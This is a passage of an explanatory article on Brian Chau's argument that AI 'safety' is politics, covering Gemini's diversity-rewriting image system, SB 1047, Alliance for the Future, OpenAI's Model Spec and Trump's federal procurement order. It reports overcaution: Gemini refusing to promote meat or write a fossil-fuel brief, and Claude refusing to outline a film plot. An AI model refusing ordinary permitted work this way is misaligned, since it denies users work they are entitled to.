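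The skew does appear in a rival product, DALL-E 3. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, asked it for "a successful person" 20 times, and every picture showed someone who appeared to be a young white man. Their tests also showed that the remedy can be crude. When they asked for "a group of rich people", the software changed this to "a diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of the pictures showed some diversity. When they asked for just "rich people", the software did not add "diverse", and the pictures generally lacked diversity. A rule triggered by the words "a group of" would apply equally to a modern office and the Continental Congress.

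Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, gives the most detailed account of Google's system, based on interviews with unnamed employees. Gemini passed each request for a picture to a smaller language model, which rewrote it. "Show me an auto mechanic" might become several requests, such as one for an Asian mechanic laughing and another for an African American woman holding a wrench. The image model then checked these requests against Google's safety rules, drew the pictures and checked them again. Google had fine-tuned the rewriting model on examples that a third model generated from several pages of instructions about diversity. One employee said the team spent "probably half of our engineering hours on this".

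If this is accurate, Chau was right that Google had deliberately fine-tuned a model to produce diversity, but wrong about which model. Solana's sources also said the team had received warnings about "overdiversification" before the launch. Solana is a fierce critic of Google's diversity policies and supplied the screenshots in Chau's article, so he isn't a neutral witness. But the general outline of the system matches what Baum and Villasenor saw in DALL-E 3.

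### Too much ethics or too little

Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team until Google fired her, argued in Time that the company had applied the lessons of her field badly. She says AI ethics starts with working out how people will foreseeably use a system, and in what context. Historical pictures are an obvious use, but she thinks Google neglected this step. In her view, it noticed that an image model would otherwise show too many white people, then applied one remedy to every request. She guesses that the employees best at foreseeing uses had too little power.

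Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer something similar. He said the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, and that Google's staff probably hadn't had the resources to do it properly in the time available.

Mitchell's account explains the failure well, and it agrees with Chau that someone at Google intervened on purpose. But she was guessing about the company's internal workings and had a professional interest in defending her field. Solana's sources partly contradict her. They said Google's Responsible AI team had championed the rewriting system, which suggests that the team had influence. Both accounts could be true if the team had the power to demand diversity but nobody was responsible for asking when it was appropriate.

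Thompson came closest to supporting Chau. On 21 February he accused Google of timidity, saying the kindest explanation was that it feared bad press. He changed his mind after seeing Gemini's written answers. Gemini refused to help promote meat or write a brief about fossil fuels, and it gave no clear answer when asked whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality, a set of rules for internet providers, had done more harm. Thompson reasoned that a timid company would have avoided such answers, which seemed to share a consistent viewpoint. He blamed Google's culture, arguing that its search monopoly had protected the company for so long that employees could come to believe they had a duty to tell users what to think. He wanted Google to remove staff who used its products for politics and the managers who had let them, up to and including the chief executive.

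Block and Reingold (2024), in *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, heard much the same from former employees, who blamed a culture that put diversity ahead of excellence. This explanation covers more than Mitchell's because it accounts for the text as well as the pictures. However, Thompson was working from a few striking examples, and other companies' chatbots also lean left in tests, so Google's culture can't be the whole reason for Gemini's written answers. A culture can also produce a slant without anyone planning it, since a team that shares an assumption may not think to test it by asking for a picture of a Viking. Solana's sources described a company where nobody was in charge, and none could name a person responsible for the failure.

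Chau's word "intentionally" is accurate about the intervention, because Google set out to change which people appeared in Gemini's pictures. Krawczyk defended that aim while complaints were coming in. Google denies that it meant to falsify history or refuse to draw white people, and Chau has found no document that shows otherwise. If Solana's sources are right about the warnings, Google launched a feature that it knew was faulty, which is a serious charge but a different one. The rewriting model's instructions would be better evidence of what Google wanted than anything in the report Chau read, but Google has not published them.

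## Chau's claim that "safety" is politics, and the replies

Chau's articles on ChatGPT and Gemini are about what chatbots will and won't write. From late 2023 he also campaigned on a different subject, whether the law should restrict AI development. During 2024 he began to treat the two as parts of one fight.

### From discrimination law to the safety movement

In 2022 Chau blamed discrimination law for the slant he saw in ChatGPT. In the Gemini article he also blamed Google's own choices and President Biden's executive order. Alliance for the Future used the Gemini story in its manifesto, which appeared in Chau's newsletter by mid-March 2024. Under the heading "AI is the Free Speech Issue of the Decade", the group wrote that "government policy is inflicting extreme political biases" on AI. It also wrote that Google's paper gave Biden's order as a motive for its content policies, but the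 sentence the group quoted as proof is about how Google chose outside testers.

The manifesto's remedies for censorship are competition from openly available models, an end to using existing laws against "heterodox" AI companies, and resistance to any law that would give the executive branch "censorship powers".

Most of the manifesto is about AI regulation rather than political bias in chatbots. The group says that well-funded activists are spreading panic about AI and that licensing schemes would protect large companies from new rivals. It wants the law to punish harmful acts rather than restrict the technology, just as the law punishes someone who uses a C++ program to commit fraud but not everyone who writes C++. A reader could accept all of this and still believe that every chatbot is neutral. The manifesto connects regulation to chatbot bias only by suggesting that a government with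 power over AI would use that power to censor.

In From the New World's *Why Policy?*, Chau explains his move to Washington by comparing machine learning to nuclear power. He says that activists who misunderstood nuclear power won over the media and then the government, which in effect banned new plants for decades, and he fears the same for machine learning. (He exaggerates, since American regulators licensed new reactors in Georgia in 2012.) He doesn't mention AI safety or biased chatbots, but a reader raised both in a comment below the post, calling "AI Safety" a "farce" that in practice teaches machines "to lie to humans" on behalf of a fringe ideology. Chau liked the comment, which suggests some sympathy with it, but it also praised his essay, and he may have liked it for that reason.

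The summary of CSPI Podcast's *The Threat of AI Regulation with Brian Chau* (2024) describes a technical argument. Chau said he was not worried about alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. He thought that many "doomers", people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, relied on poor analogies and knew little about the technology. Hanania, the host, had wondered whether political inertia would block regulation anyway, but wrote that Chau made a case for taking the danger of regulation seriously.

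Chau's main target that summer was SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models. In *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, an August 2024 post in From the New World, he said the bill would harm research to satisfy the "baseless, non-empirical concerns of unscientific Doomer billionaires". In another post from about the same time, he defined AI safety as "The fusion of Effective Altruism and pre-existing political interests to control AI."

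This definition is the closest Chau comes to saying that safety is politics, though the politics he has in mind mostly differ from those of his earlier articles. He writes that effective altruists had absorbed older arguments about terrorism, social media and party politics, and had begun to present SB 1047 as a bill about bioterrorism. Fear of bioterrorism isn't especially left-wing, and the post doesn't mention content filters or ChatGPT's answers.

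Much of the post is a long quotation from an ally, Dean Ball, and readers could easily mistake Ball's words for Chau's. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, Ball, not Chau, attributed the bill to "a fusion of two toxic phenomena": effective altruists' influence on the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, and the California legislature's wish to regulate for the whole country.

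### One word for two kinds of work

Chau never sets out the whole argument in one place. Put together from his articles and the manifesto, it has three steps:

1. AI companies describe their limits on offensive content as "safety".
2. Those limits carry a political view.
3. A law that requires AI to be safe would therefore give that political view legal force.

The first step is true. Google called Gemini's refusal to promote a flat Earth "safer", and users have started using the word this way too. Jim Rutt, who interviewed Chau in early 2025, complained about "safety" when the chatbot Claude refused to outline a film about a lawyer who gets away with murder. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared the term to "election integrity", which everyone supports but people define differently.

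The second step is partly true, since most tests find that chatbots lean left, although the companies' rules explain only some of that.

The third step works only if "safety" has the same meaning in the law as it does at the companies, and in SB 1047 it did not. Ball describes the bill as providing for official safety guidelines and making developers liable for major crimes that other people committed with their models. Nothing in that description would make a chatbot refuse to compare crime rates between immigrants and other people. Ball also mentions AB 2930, a separate California bill on "algorithmic bias", which would have been a more natural target for someone worried about political slant.

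A better version of the argument depends on how much discretion a law gives officials. Biden's order did cover both dangerous models and discrimination. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 283*, Chau said the administration had used government purchasing and informal agreements with companies to pursue its diversity goals. He also feared that a federal standards agency, once it had the power to test models, would go on to block their release. If a regulator can decide what counts as unsafe, it might begin with weapons and later turn to offensive speech. A law that lists the harms it covers, such as mass deaths or attacks on power stations, gives the regulator much less discretion.

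In the same interview Chau listed regulatory bureaucracy, conflicting state laws and censorship as three separate concerns, but he didn't always keep them separate. After describing a "woke" panic in Silicon Valley, he said congressional Democrats had found little evidence for such fears. He seems to have meant their letter against SB 1047, which was about catastrophic harm.

Chau also answered the fear of catastrophe itself, with a story in which a member of Congress asks Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, whether its AI model might give someone the recipe for a toxin, and Zuckerberg finds the recipe on Google. This is a reasonable reply to worries about facts anyone can look up, but it doesn't cover a model that corrects a user's mistakes or carries out difficult steps for them. Chau was also talking about the models of early 2025.

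Others have said outright what Chau only implies. In a March 2026 post, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, called Humans First "a censorship power play". The group campaigns for AI safety among conservatives. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported that the post had more than 21 million views and that Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, shared it. Sacks was recommending an article by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel, who said that people with ties to effective altruism had set up the group to attract the right.

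The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* describes a programme of regulation and "content governance" and calls it, in almost the same phrase, "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language". *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence*, from the same outlet, goes further and accuses the movement of "building the infrastructure for automated censorship".

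According to Fortune (2025), Sacks had earlier said that the movement's donors manufactured public distrust of AI. He cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces much of the funding for such groups to a few wealthy effective altruists. A group's funding is a fair subject for scrutiny, and it may explain why Humans First exists, but it is not evidence that the group wants to censor anyone. To show that, Sacks would need to point to a proposal by the group to restrict what chatbots may write about politics.

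### Replies from people who fear a catastrophe

Some people who work on catastrophic risk agree with the first half of Chau's complaint. They say that when a company calls a blocked swear word or a refused picture "AI safety", the public concludes that the whole field is about policing manners. They suspect that the companies mostly want to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, and wish the companies would say so. They also object that a filter hides a model's bad output without making the model less able to produce it, which can make the system look safer than it is.

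They propose using different names for the two kinds of work. That would clear up the confusion over the word "safety", but it wouldn't address Chau's fear that one agency would end up in charge of both. Others in the field doubt that filters have harmed its reputation much, since people who work on extinction risk and people who work on discrimination were quarreling before ChatGPT existed. They add that some limits are obviously useful, such as those that prevent a company's chatbot from threatening people.

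Another reply is that the two kinds of work share a technical problem. If a company can't reliably make its chatbot follow a rule about politeness, it probably can't make it follow a rule about weapons either. Gemini's image generation is a small example. Google wanted it to show a variety of people, and it produced pictures of black Nazis. On this view, an embarrassing failure over content does little harm and is a warning of more serious failures.

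The method Chau found in OpenAI's research can also be used to argue for safety work. OpenAI and Rozado each changed a model's attitudes with a small set of examples. Chau finds this encouraging, because anyone with an open model can undo a slant. But if changing a model's values is this easy, a hostile government or a dishonest employee could do it too, perhaps without users noticing. People who draw this conclusion want better ways to find out what values a model has learned and who put them there. Chau should want this too, since it would help settle his charge against OpenAI.

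On The Jim Rutt Show, Chau answered the ethical question in terms of the distribution of power. He fears an economy that depends on AI controlled by about three people, which he compared to Saudi Arabia and its oil. Many safety advocates share this fear but disagree with him about whether giving everyone access to powerful models would reduce the danger or add to it.

### Transformer's investigation

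In 2024 Transformer's *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau* questioned Chau's standing as a voice on policy, reporting that he had a history of racist and sexist remarks. Transformer said he falsely called George Floyd, the black man whose murder by a police officer set off protests in 2020, a "domestic abuser". It also reported that he repeatedly described the United States as a "Black Supremacist country", wrote that many young women were "undateable" and implied that transgender people are mentally ill. Chau did not respond to its request for comment.

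Transformer also said that Alliance for the Future had made false claims about SB 1047, including that a new state body with "police powers" could jail developers for doing research. Chau stood by part of this in his August post, writing that the amended bill would fine researchers where the earlier version would have arrested them. The criminal penalty in the earlier version was for perjury, so a developer could be prosecuted for lying to the state about precautions, but not for doing research.

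These findings are a good reason to check Chau's descriptions of a bill against its text. They may also help explain why he sees hostility to white people in a test of pronouns. They don't show whether OpenAI's filter treats groups unequally. Answering that requires test results that other people can repeat.

### OpenAI's new rules and the federal order

In February 2025 OpenAI expanded its Model Spec, the public rulebook for how its models should behave. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* reported that ChatGPT would discuss more controversial subjects and present the main viewpoints without taking an editorial position. It would help a user start a tobacco company without moralising, for example, but would still refuse to forge a doctor's signature.

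One of OpenAI's examples shows how hard it is to be neutral. The model should say yes when asked whether black lives matter. It should also say yes when asked whether all lives matter, but add that people who rejected the premise of the Black Lives Matter movement have used that phrase. TechRadar's writer expected the added context to annoy people on one side and seem inadequate to those on the other.

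OpenAI said that the changes had no political motive. TechRadar was sceptical, because people who had accused the company of bias had just come to power in Washington. Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI had told its reviewers not to favour any political group as early as 2022, but a hostile government gave it a stronger reason to act. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design*, published on 15 July 2025, promised "objectivity by default" and said the company had held feedback sessions with groups from across the political spectrum.

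Eight days later President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the second, "ideological neutrality": models must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

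There is no evidence that Chau influenced OpenAI's rules or the order. Chau's *Mr. DeepSeek Goes to Washington* (2025), published the month before Trump signed the order, includes a note describing him as the founder of an AI startup.

Agencies have applied the order unevenly, mainly through contracts and paperwork. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, issued a contract clause on AI that became mandatory on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reported that the agency had removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" after two rounds of public comment. Contractors need only make "reasonable efforts" to put accuracy and objectivity first, though the agency can still ask how they test their models. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University whose "Hallelujah" the headline quotes,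 said the changes showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually".

The Pentagon was firmer. In a memo dated 20 October, its head of contracting policy told the armed services that compliance was mandatory and sent them model contract language. They may adapt that language to the risks of each purchase. Harper notes that buyers may get less information from a reseller than from the company that built the model.

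### Whether the order meets Chau's own objection

Chau objected to Biden's order because he believed a government had changed a chatbot's political views, partly through purchasing rules, which he told Rutt can distort what contractors build. Trump's order also uses purchasing rules, but it is much more direct because it sets conditions on what a model may write and names one side's ideas as an example of dogma. If it was improper for Biden to influence chatbots through purchasing rules, it is hard to defend Trump doing the same.

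A defender of the order could answer that it asks for neutrality and applies only to models the government buys, and a public agency has good reason not to want a partisan assistant. But companies may prefer to train one model for everyone, and then the government's terms would also affect private users. Someone must also decide what is neutral, and the clause Will describes reserves the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, said she did not know exactly what that meant, and worried that officials could label a view ideological and then refuse to work with a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause still left some room for such abuse, though less than earlier drafts did.

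The word "intentionally" also limits the order. A company that wrote a political position into its training examples would break the rule, but one whose model picked up a lean from the web or its raters might not. The provision therefore fits the deliberate slant Chau alleges better than the accidental slant that probably accounts for much of what the tests measure. An official trying to enforce it would have the same difficulty as Chau in proving what a company meant to do.

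The exception for judgments that users can see is closer to what Chau and his allies asked for. Their manifesto called for many models with different political outlooks, and a company could presumably sell the government a conservative or progressive model if it disclosed that outlook.
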